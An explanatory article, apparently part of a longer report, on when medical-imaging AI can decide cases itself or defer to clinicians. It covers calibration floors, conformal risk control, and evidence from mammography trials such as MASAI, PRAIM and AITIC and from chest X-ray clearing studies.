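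Testing many rules requires even more cases, because one rule may do well by luck. Li and Yu tested rules for acting on chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic and asked whether a rule would wrongly take no action on at most 1% of abnormal cases. To support that claim, they would have needed at least 1,233 abnormal cases for their full family of rules, or 459 for a single rule, but they had 366.

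### The confident-error floor

Now suppose that for a fraction e of women the score is uninformative, perhaps because the tumour is of a type the model can't detect. The true risk of these women is simply the prevalence, taken here as 0.7%, whatever the model states. A woman with a stated risk of q then has a true risk of

**(1 − e)q + 0.007e**

Setting this equal to 0.10% gives a cut-off for the stated risk of (0.001 − 0.007e)/(1 − e).

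| Share of uninformative scores (e) | Cut-off for stated risk | True risk when the stated risk is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.094% | 0.007% |
| 5% | 0.068% | 0.035% |
| 10% | 0.033% | 0.070% |
| 14% | 0.002% | 0.098% |
| 15% | none | 0.105% |

The last column is a floor. If e is above about 14%, even a stated risk of zero doesn't justify clearing a woman.

Lowering the threshold can't bring the cancer rate among cleared women below the floor. If e is 5%, then 5,000 of 100,000 women with stated risks close to zero have uninformative scores, and 35 of those 5,000 have cancer. If the hospital lowers the threshold until it clears only half of the 100,000, about 17 of the cancers remain among the 50,000 cleared women, which is the same rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same problem in models that classify satellite images. Under distribution shifts such as added cloud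 and blur, the models made confident errors that deferring on confidence couldn't remove on 9.9% of test images.

The formula assumes that uninformative scores are spread evenly along the scale. This may be optimistic, because tumours the model can't detect are likely to get low scores. If 5% of all women have uninformative scores and all are in the lowest-scoring third, then e in that third is 15% and the hospital should clear nobody.

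A hospital can look for the floor in its own records. If the observed cancer rate stays near 0.04% as the stated risk falls from 0.05% to 0.005%, then e is roughly 0.04/0.7, or 6%. An isotonic fit would flatten in the same place, so a hospital that recalibrates this way has already allowed for these errors and shouldn't subtract them again. Platt scaling would usually miss the floor because its curve keeps falling. Neither method can detect errors on kinds of cases missing from the records.

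### Adding a second signal

To get below the floor, the hospital needs a second signal that works on cases where the score fails. Suppose e is 20%, and a second check flags 80% of the uninformative cases and 10% of the others. Among the women it doesn't flag, e falls to about 5%, so the hospital can clear those with a stated risk below 0.067%. However, the check sends 24% of all women to a reader regardless of their score.

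Image-quality rules are the simplest such check. In *RetinaGuard*, Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026) built a system that screens photographs of the retina for many diseases and predicts the chance that its own decision is unsafe, meaning that it misjudges whether the eye is normal or misses a disease. Under severe blur, 72% of decisions were unsafe, but the average predicted chance of an unsafe decision fell from 36% to 13%. A separate rule measured properties such as sharpness and brightness and referred unusual photographs before any diagnosis. With the stronger of two diagnostic models, the rule cut the worst rate of unsafe accepted decisions from 53% to 28% of all images, and with the weaker model from 60% to 8%. The rule only partly detected severe loss of contrast.

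A quality rule doesn't have to use a clinician's time. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, a field study of an app that checks for mouth lesions, a poor photograph prompted health workers to take another immediately.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Sulman and colleagues added one with a different design, trained on the same public dataset. Using its disagreements with the weaker diagnostic model to detect unsafe decisions raised the AUROC by 0.058. With the stronger model, the gain was 0.004, which could easily be chance. The second model was also wrong in 160 of the stronger model's 229 unsafe decisions.

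Out-of-distribution checks measure how far a case is from the training data. They can flag images from an unfamiliar scanner or of a badly positioned breast, but they may miss a rare tumour in an otherwise ordinary mammogram.

The simplest option is to exclude certain kinds of cases from automatic clearing. A hospital could send every woman with earlier breast surgery to a reader, because the cancer rate among such women in the FDA-approved tool's low-risk category was so uncertain. This requires only an accurate medical record, but it doesn't protect groups nobody thought to list.

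### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past cases to set a cut-off, then gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. The set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true diagnosis in at least a chosen share of cases, 1 − α.

For a 90% guarantee (α = 0.1), a hospital could take 99 past cases that the model didn't train on. For each case, it would compute 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a larger value means a worse prediction. It would then take the 90th smallest value, or in general the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that value is 0.7, the set of possible diagnoses for the next patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. The AI could decide cases with exactly one diagnosis in the set and defer the rest.

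The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, because a worse model produces larger sets. The main condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the new patient is as likely as any past patient to appear at any place in the sequence. Roughly, the new patient must come from the same population as the past ones.

The basic version is almost useless in cancer screening, because a system that labeled every woman "normal" would meet a 99% guarantee while missing every cancer.

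Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to other losses, as long as the loss can't rise when the rule becomes more cautious. *CRC-Router* (2026) applies it to the chance that the AI's finding is both accepted and wrong. For mammography, the equivalent is the chance that the AI clears a woman who has cancer. The hospital would choose the highest clearing cut-off that satisfies

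**(missed cancers in the past cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α**

If the limit is 0.3 missed cancers per 1,000 women screened, the threshold could be set at the highest cut-off that misses no more than five cancers in 20,000 past cases.

The extra 1 counts the next woman as a missed cancer. If the hospital could include her true result when it set the cut-off, she would be equally likely to be any of the n + 1 women, so her expected loss would equal their average, which would be at most α. Assuming the worst about her makes the actual cut-off at least as cautious as the one the hospital would set if it knew her result.

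### What the guarantee leaves out

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the guarantee is an average over possible sets of past cases as well as over patients. A hospital has only one set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. When Sulman and colleagues repeatedly resplit their data with a limit of 5%, the rate of unsafe accepted decisions averaged 4.9%, but it was about 6.9% or more in a tenth of the splits. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) contrasts this guarantee with high-probability versions, which keep the risk below the limit for all but a small share of possible sets of past cases. Those versions need more data or a lower cut-off, much like the upper limits for score bands.

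The limit is also a percentage of all patients, including those the AI defers. In the main test, Sulman and colleagues' system accepted 37.7% of images, and 5.5% of all images were both accepted and unsafe. About 15% of its accepted decisions were therefore unsafe, although the limit was 5%.

Limiting the error rate among accepted cases is harder, because that rate can rise when a more cautious rule defers a case the model got right. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) derives a guarantee that the rate will stay within the chosen limit plus an allowance of up to about 2K/(n + 1). In this formula, n is the number of cases used to set the cut-off, and K is, on average, the furthest the cut-off moves in the ranking of those cases when one is left out. With 20,000 cases and a K of 10, the allowance is 0.1 percentage points, which barely changes a limit of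 5% but doubles a limit of 0.1%.

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* presents another method, StratCP, which limits the expected share of the AI's decisions that are wrong and separately calibrates sets of possible diagnoses for deferred patients. The lab tested it on predicting whether brain tumours have a mutation in the IDH gene. With a limit of 5%, 4.6% of the mutation calls it accepted were wrong, compared with 9.6% for ordinary conformal prediction.

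Even a limit on the error rate among cleared women doesn't replace the cost-based threshold. If most cleared women have almost no risk, a rule can clear some women with a 1% risk and still keep the average below 0.10%. The cost formula would send those higher-risk women to a clinician. A hospital could use the cost formula to set the threshold and the conformal limit as a check on the total number of missed cancers.

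Averages can hide a badly served group in the same way. Suppose the AI clears 0.02% of women without earlier surgery despite an undetected cancer, and 0.12% of women with earlier surgery, who make up a tenth of those screened. The overall rate is 0.03%, so the programme meets its limit even though the second group has six times the risk of the first. In Li and Yu's study of skin lesions, the data could support only the overall claim. Their rule passed a test of whether it would send at most 5% of serious cancers to routine follow-up. But only 42 of the cases were squamous-cell carcinomas, and although the rule made no errors on them, the upper limit on its error rate for that cancer was 21.6% after correction for multiple tests.

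Some methods give guarantees for separate groups of patients, but *When accuracy hides risk* notes that a patient's group must be known when the rule is applied. Age and previous surgery are in the record, whereas the type of tumour isn't known until after the diagnosis. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case without assumptions about the data. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman (2024) criticises medical papers that describe conformal prediction as though it gave personalised uncertainty.

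The guarantee can also fail at a new site, where exchangeability no longer holds. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) set a rule on retinal photographs from one site so that it would miss at most 15% of blood-vessel pixels. At another site it missed 27%, with no sign of the failure in its output. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression couldn't help, because the conformal procedure chooses its cut-off by rank and they don't change the ranking. Six labelled photographs from each new site were enough to restore a valid limit. But six mammograms would provide almost no information about a risk of 0.10%, because most mammograms contain no cancer, whereas each retinal photograph contains many vessel pixels.

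Sulman and colleagues' system also exceeded its 5% limit on unsafe accepted decisions, despite referring 87.4% of cases when tested on photographs from a different population. It accepted unsafe decisions on 6.8% of all images, which means more than half of the decisions it accepted were unsafe, though errors in the outside labels may account for part of that.

### Do more signals beat better calibration?

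Combining several signals might make up for the many ways a single confidence score can fail. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested this on a non-medical problem with similar trade-offs. Their model predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. The penalty for a missed warm day is 100 times that for an expert review, and the penalty for a false alarm is three times that for a review.

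They trained an error predictor on six groups of signals, including the model's confidence, disagreement among several models, and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But it led to worse decisions, with an average loss equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for a version of Chow's rule that used the model's own confidence.

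This probably happened because the decisions depended on very small risks. When the model predicted a safe day, a review was worthwhile if the chance of error was above 1%. The error predictor was trained on 1,195 days with about 100 errors, too few to estimate such small chances well. It sent 44% of days for review, compared with 31% under Chow's rule. A clearing threshold of 0.10% would require even finer estimates.

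Yu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 12 other models, and this time they also recalibrated each model's confidence on the same data the error predictor used. Deferring cases based on the six signals cost less than using recalibrated confidence for seven of the models, but slightly more on average, and the difference could have been due to chance. Most of the error predictor's benefit over raw confidence therefore seems to have come from recalibration.

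Sulman and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they studied river temperatures with simulated reviewers, so the results are only suggestive for medicine. For the stronger of their models, several measures of the model's own uncertainty helped, while image quality, explanation maps and the second model added no clear benefit on ordinary images. A hospital should probably recalibrate first, then add a signal only for a specific failure that confidence can't reveal, such as a blurred image.

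Yu and colleagues also tried their distance check at ten other river stations. It flagged every day at every station, so experts would have had to review everything. Reviewing everything gave the lowest loss at eight of the ten stations, assuming that reviewers were always right. The check correctly detected that the model was in unfamiliar conditions, but it couldn't identify which days needed review.

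### Calibrating the team

The errors that reach patients come from the AI and the clinician together, and the team can be miscalibrated even when the AI is calibrated. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves several results about team calibration. It defines calibration within groups of patients. The AI and the human may group patients differently, and calibration is a stronger requirement when the groups are finer.

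One way to combine the two opinions is Bayes' rule. Suppose the AI estimates a 2% risk and the reader, with the usual sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.97, finds nothing. The combined risk is

**(0.02 × 0.2)/(0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.97) = 0.42%**

This assumes that, among women with cancer, the reader's chance of missing it doesn't depend on the AI's score. If the reader catches only half of the cancers that the AI scores at 2%, the combined risk is 1.04%, and the formula gives less than half of that.

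Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, when this independence assumption holds, the combined prediction stays calibrated for the AI's groups. It generally isn't calibrated for the human's groups, because a single answer such as "normal" loses the finer distinctions the person made. They also show that better calibration of the AI can make the combination worse when both rely on the same information, since that information is counted twice. In their test on everyday photographs labelled by people, the combination was most accurate when the AI's calibration error was 0.22, although better-calibrated versions were available. In a test on skin lesions, where a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated AI gave the best results.

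Deferral avoids this problem because only one party decides each case, but it relies on the rejector to choose the right one. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector makes the best choices only if it can distinguish the cases where the human is better from those where the AI is. This may be impossible if the human has information the rejector lacks. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a radiologist is right 99% of the time with a woman's previous mammogram and 75% without it. If half the women have a previous mammogram but the rejector can't tell which, it can use only the radiologist's average accuracy of 87%, so it never defers. Better calibration of the AI wouldn't fix this, but telling the rejector which women have a previous mammogram would.

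### The cost of deferring when in doubt

A missed cancer is much worse than a clinician's read, but that does not by itself justify deferring every case where the model's confidence is in doubt. Suppose a programme is unsure whether the true risk for 20,000 women is 0.06% or 0.20%. The table compares deferring them all with clearing them all, using the losses from the example.

| | If the risk is 0.06% | If the risk is 0.20% |
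|---|---|---|
| Cancers among them | 12 | 40 |
| Cancers the readers find | about 10 | 32 |
| Needless recalls | 600 | about 600 |
| Net effect, in needless recalls | loses 640 | gains 1,600 |

Deferring is better if there is more than about a 29% chance that the higher risk is the true one. A programme can therefore defer even if it thinks the higher risk is probably wrong, but not if the chance is remote. Deferring this group also takes about 740 hours of radiologists' time, if each woman has two reads of 67 seconds.

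The calculation assumes that the extra work doesn't affect the other reads. If the women the programme already defers include 600 cancers, and a heavier workload lowers the readers' sensitivity from 80% to 75%, the readers would miss 30 more of those cancers. Even if the higher risk were correct, the extra misses would turn the gain of 1,600 into a loss of about 1,400. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also warns that experts may disagree and that a hurried correction may be wrong.

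Yu and colleagues calculate that deferral increases accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the deferred cases. The model's accuracy on those cases was about 93% in the river study. With simulated reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 84.2%, even though the deferral rule took their errors into account. A more cautious rule also defers easier cases, so the reviewer has to be even more accurate to improve on the model. Accuracy is the wrong measure in screening, but the comparison still has to use the readers' performance on the cases the rule would add.

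## What have trials of deferral in radiology found?

Most of the evidence on deferral comes from breast screening, where studies have given the AI very different amounts of authority. In some it only labels mammograms, while in others it replaces the second reader or clears women without a human reader. Averaging the results would hide these differences. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled cancer detection across three prospective trials but advised against using the pooled figure because the trials addressed different questions.

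### Where decision referral began

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulates decision referral on German mammograms. Vara made the AI and funded the study. The AI scores each examination from 0 to 1 and decides those that fall below a lower cut-off or above an upper one. A radiologist decides the rest without seeing the AI's output.

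They tested it on 2,793 examinations with cancer and 80,058 normal ones, from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. They weighted the results to match the cancer rate in ordinary screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

Decision referral did better than a radiologist on both measures while clearing 63.0% of examinations, even though the AI alone did worse on both. It worked because the AI decided only the examinations with extreme scores, on which it was more accurate than the radiologists.

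The comparison is with one radiologist, although Germany uses two. The data included only cancers that double reading had found, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and the AI could get no credit for finding cancers that both readers missed. If decision referral with a single radiologist had replaced double reading, the programme would have missed about a tenth of the cancers in the data.

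Leibig and colleagues set the lower cut-off by choosing how many of the cancers had to score above it, and reported results for four choices. These results can be used to estimate the cancer rate among the additional women cleared at each looser setting, assuming 6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women.

| Cancers kept above the cut-off | Examinations cleared | Cancer rate among the women added |
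|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44.5% | 0.01% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 0.07% |
| 97% (main setting) | 63.0% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 0.11% |

These rates are rough, because the first column comes from the data used to set the cut-offs and the second from the test data. They also count only cancers that readers found. In the mammography example, the AI should clear women whose true risk is below 0.10%. Readers in that example catch 80% of cancers, so they would find cancer in about 0.08% of women at that threshold. By that standard, the main setting is acceptable and the loosest one clears too many women. The researchers chose the setting that raised sensitivity most without lowering specificity, rather than weighing harms in this way.

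### Labels and warnings

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, in which 12 German screening sites used a later version of Vara's system in routine work. The AI tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these examinations normal, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Radiologists still signed off every examination, so coverage was 0%.

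The radiologists also chose whether to use the AI for each examination. The AI group consists of examinations that at least one of the two readers viewed with the AI, and the control group consists of the rest. This was a serious problem because radiologists could see the normal tags in their worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI's software, then switched to their usual software for the others, so the control group had a higher proportion of suspicious examinations than the AI group.

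Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its readers and its tag, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
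| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a 16% higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The adjustment is reasonable, and the result held up under several alternative methods, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed it.

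About 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on interval cancers, which would help show how many of the additional findings mattered.

Radiologists accepted 1,077 safety-net warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two false-positive recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader might have flagged some of them.

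Radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose examinations had been tagged normal and found 45 cancers, or about 67 false alarms per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The gain in cancer detection would have shrunk only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group.

Clearing all 262,055 tagged examinations would have saved reading time equivalent to about 13,100 needless recalls, using the worked example's value for reading time. It would also have avoided 3,022 actual needless recalls, but missed 45 cancers. Clearing is therefore better unless a missed cancer is more than about 360 times as bad as a needless recall, and the highest ratio discussed earlier was 162. Interval cancers among these women wouldn't change the comparison, because the readers missed those too.

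The count of 45 cancers may be too low. Readers found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. The difference may be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their software, but the tag may also have made some radiologists less careful. At the control group's rate, the tagged examinations would have yielded about 61 cancers, and the break-even ratio would fall to about 260.

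PRAIM is also weaker evidence on reading speed than it appears. Reading time averaged 67 seconds for examinations without the normal tag and 39 seconds for those with it, which Sossavi and colleagues report as a fall in median reading time. PRAIM couldn't time readers who worked without the AI, and the tagged examinations were probably easier.

### One reader or two

MASAI, the Swedish trial, avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomising 105,934 women. Its AI, Transpara, sorts examinations into ten risk categories, and in the AI group only examinations in category 10 had two readers. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations in the three highest categories. The control group had ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

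| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial tested whether the AI can decide who needs a second reader. It provides no evidence that screening is safe without a radiologist. Gommers likewise says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the results don't support replacing health professionals with AI.

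The ecancer report also calls the 12% difference in interval cancers a reduction, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the AI group was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. It succeeded narrowly, because the interval's upper limit of 18% was just below the 20% margin.

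That margin is wide compared with the time saved. A 20% increase would mean 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, which is equivalent to 35 needless recalls if a missed cancer is as bad as 100. Cutting reads by 44%, as MASAI did, saves the equivalent of only 22 needless recalls, with reading time weighted as in the example. An AI could therefore stay within such a margin and still do more harm than good. MASAI's results were much better than its margin required.

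The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the control group (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some may be dangerous cancers caught early, which would be a real benefit, and others may never have caused harm, but detecting either kind raises measured sensitivity. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which is encouraging, but the trial was not designed to test those differences.

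The effect of the rule "category 10 gets two readers" also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on the same examinations. The older version put 87.1% of screen-detected cancers in category 10, and the newer one put 93.5% there. A programme that updated the software and kept the rule would roughly halve the share of these cancers that get a single reader, from 12.9% to 6.5%. This update would be an improvement, but another could increase that share even if the threshold stayed the same.

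Another arrangement uses the AI as the second reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, combined a live test with simulations. Their study, GEMINI, covered 10,889 women screened in one Scottish region in 2023. Everyone had ordinary double reading. If the AI recommended recall and the readers did not, a panel of two or three senior readers looked again. The panel reviewed 1,345 examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that ordinary reading had found.

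De Vries and colleagues simulated the rest of GEMINI. The AI had scored every examination in the background, so they could calculate the results of 17 workflows they had specified in advance. Four of these workflows show the range of results.

| Workflow | Cancers found | Recalls | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an extra reader (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces the second reader if it and the first reader both say "normal" | no change | −12.2% | −37% |
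| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | one fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Second workflow plus the extra read (main workflow) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The saving is 31% if one person handles each extra review. It falls to 25% with two people and 19% with three, so the panels that found the 11 cancers would have saved less. Work can also move to arbitration when AI is the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an NHS study of Google's system, found that initial reads fell by 46.4% but arbitration reads rose by 60.3%.

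GEMINI is too small to establish that these workflows are safe. A workflow that misses none of 106 cancers could still have a true miss rate of nearly 3%. The three-year follow-up for interval cancers is also incomplete. In all 17 workflows, at least one person read each mammogram.

The same will be true of EDITH, which CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November. The trial will include 660,000 women at about 30 centres and will randomise clinic days instead of individual women, according to its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. One group will have standard double reading. In the second group, the AI will look for cancers after an NHS expert has read the images, and in the third it will assess the images before the experts do, according to the University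 of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026).

EDITH should measure interval cancer rates much more precisely than MASAI. If the three groups are equal in size and the English rate of 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women holds, each group will have about 660 interval cancers. Ignoring the effect of randomising by day, that is enough to measure a difference between two groups to within about 11%. Follow-up lasts four years after each woman's screening episode, so those results are a long way off. EDITH won't test automatic clearing, because a person will read every image.

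### Clearing mammograms without a reader

The closest test of automatic clearing is AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, described in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026). It applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, the AI system Transpara cleared examinations in categories 1 to 7, and two radiologists read those in categories 8 to 10 with its support. The radiologists in the standard strategy also read the examinations Transpara cleared, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

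| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Workload fell by 63.6%, detection rose by 15.2%, and recalls rose by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The limit for non-inferiority on recall was a 5% increase, so the AI strategy failed that test.

That failure isn't a strong argument against the strategy. The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, so it caused about six more false alarms for each additional cancer. That is acceptable even by the lowest ratio inferred from radiologists' behaviour, which is 18. The value of finding the additional cancers is less certain. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ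 but only 10.1% more invasive cancers.

The increase in detection also says little about clearing, because the trial changed two things at once. Clearing can't find a cancer. It can only save reads and lose some of the cancers that readers would have found. OncoDaily gives the counts needed to separate the effects:

- Both strategies found 174 cancers.
- Only the AI strategy found another 54.
- Only the standard strategy found another 24. The AI had cleared 11 of these women. It had passed the other 13 to radiologists, who did not recall them.

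AI-supported reading therefore gained 54 cancer detections and lost 13, a net gain of 41. Clearing lost 11 detections. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a summary by Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it, but omits the 13 detections lost with AI-supported reading.

A programme could use the AI's support on every examination without letting it clear any. It would keep the 41 and probably find some of the 11 cancers, but its radiologists would have to read 19,917 more examinations twice. That is about 3,600 reads for each of the 11 cancers, or 39 hours of reading at the 39 seconds PRAIM's radiologists spent on an examination with a normal tag.

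The results differed between the two kinds of imaging in the trial. *Digital mammography* produces flat X-ray images. *Tomosynthesis* combines several X-ray images taken from different angles into thin slices, so that overlapping tissue hides less. The last row of the table shows the number of known cancers divided by the number of examinations cleared.

| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
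| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Examinations cleared | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Change in cancers found per 1,000 | +1.6 | little change |
| Change in recall rate | +1.3 points | little change |
| Known cancers among those cleared | 2 | 9 |
| Known cancer rate among those cleared | 0.02% | 0.10% |

Among women cleared at the same cut-off, the known cancer rate was about five times as high when the images came from tomosynthesis. The true ratio is very uncertain because there were only 11 cancers, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. One possible reason is that radiologists see more cancers on tomosynthesis, so they found more of the cancers in women the AI had cleared.

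In the worked example, reading the cleared tomosynthesis examinations would find nine cancers, a benefit equivalent to avoiding 900 needless recalls. The added reading time and false alarms would be equivalent to about 730 needless recalls. For digital mammography, the benefit would be equivalent to 200 and the burden to about 860. The cut-off of 7 therefore looks right for digital mammography but slightly too high for tomosynthesis, and a hospital that used both should probably have two thresholds.

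The simulation that cleared only women with scores of 3 or lower supports the same conclusion. It used tomosynthesis images from a Swedish trial, and Sossavi and colleagues' figures show that detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000. Even at that much lower cut-off, about 0.08% of the women cleared had a cancer that was missed.

AITIC cannot compare the two strategies on interval cancers, because a woman whose cancer either strategy found would go on to diagnosis. Any interval cancer must therefore be one that both strategies missed. Following up the cleared women would still show their full cancer rate, including the cancers that the standard readers overlooked.

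ScreenPoint Medical says Transpara's current certification does not cover clearing without a radiologist. Vara's system is now certified for this, but both Vara studies described here simulated clearing.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Automatic clearing has gone further with chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that separates normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8% (confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). Pooled specificity was 94.8%, but its interval runs from 53.0% to 99.7%, so the estimate gives little idea of how much work an AI would save.

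The share of X-rays cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The 42.3% that Vasilev and colleagues give as a weighted average is actually the unweighted average of the 12 datasets in their table. Weighting by the number of X-rays raises it to about 77%, because the three largest studies cleared the highest shares. Neither average is a good guide for a particular hospital, as the following figures, calculated from the review's counts, show.

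| Study | X-rays | Share abnormal | Share cleared | Sensitivity | Abnormal among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive examinations, Moscow | 575,549 | 45% | 54.8% | 99.9% | 0.09% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71.5% | 96.2% | 0.08% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 0.10% |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 20,944 | 61% | 28.6% | 97.6% | 5.0% |

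In the first three rows, about 1 in 1,000 cleared X-rays was abnormal, but the Indian system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, while the Moscow system missed almost none. The Indian system's error rate among cleared X-rays was low only because so few of the people had anything wrong. In Singapore, the system's sensitivity was almost equal to the pooled figure, but 1 in 20 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal because most of the hospital's patients were ill. A cut-off that works for healthy people at a screening centre could therefore be dangerous in a hospital, even if sensitivity stays the same.

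The Moscow study is the only large one conducted in real working conditions. Yuriy Vasilev led both the study and the review, in which he and his colleagues treat the study's 54.8% as the share of X-rays other services can expect to clear. The study's results are hard to accept as reported. According to the review's table, the AI made no false alarms, which would mean that all of the roughly 260,000 X-rays it did not clear were abnormal. Yet the review gives the usual share of abnormal chest X-rays as 1% to 20%. A likely explanation is that the study counted X-rays as abnormal because the AI had not cleared them.

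The review concludes that these systems are ready for clinical use, though it rates the certainty of its evidence as low. Five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias, and only two were prospective. Most of the 11 studies also treated all abnormalities alike, so a missed pneumothorax counted the same as a missed old scar.

### Where the thresholds came from

Almost all these studies tested a fixed cut-off for estimated risk. None of the five main mammography studies derived its cut-off from the harms of a missed cancer and a needless recall.

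| Study | Score | Source of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | risk from 0 to 1 | best gain in sensitivity on past data without losing specificity |
| PRAIM | risk from 0 to 1, from two models | past German data, with about 60% of examinations tagged normal |
| MASAI | risk category, 1 to 10 | manufacturer's default |
| GEMINI | risk from 0 to 1 | manufacturer's settings, tuned on past local data |
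| AITIC | risk category, 1 to 10 | categories 1 to 7 counted as low risk |

Of the earlier studies in Sossavi and colleagues' review that used a cut-off, all but one also took the manufacturer's default or fixed the value in advance. One American simulation set its threshold at the lowest score of any cancer that radiologists had caught in its tuning data, and cleared every case below it. This lets a single unusual cancer determine the threshold for everyone, even though the rule seems cautious.

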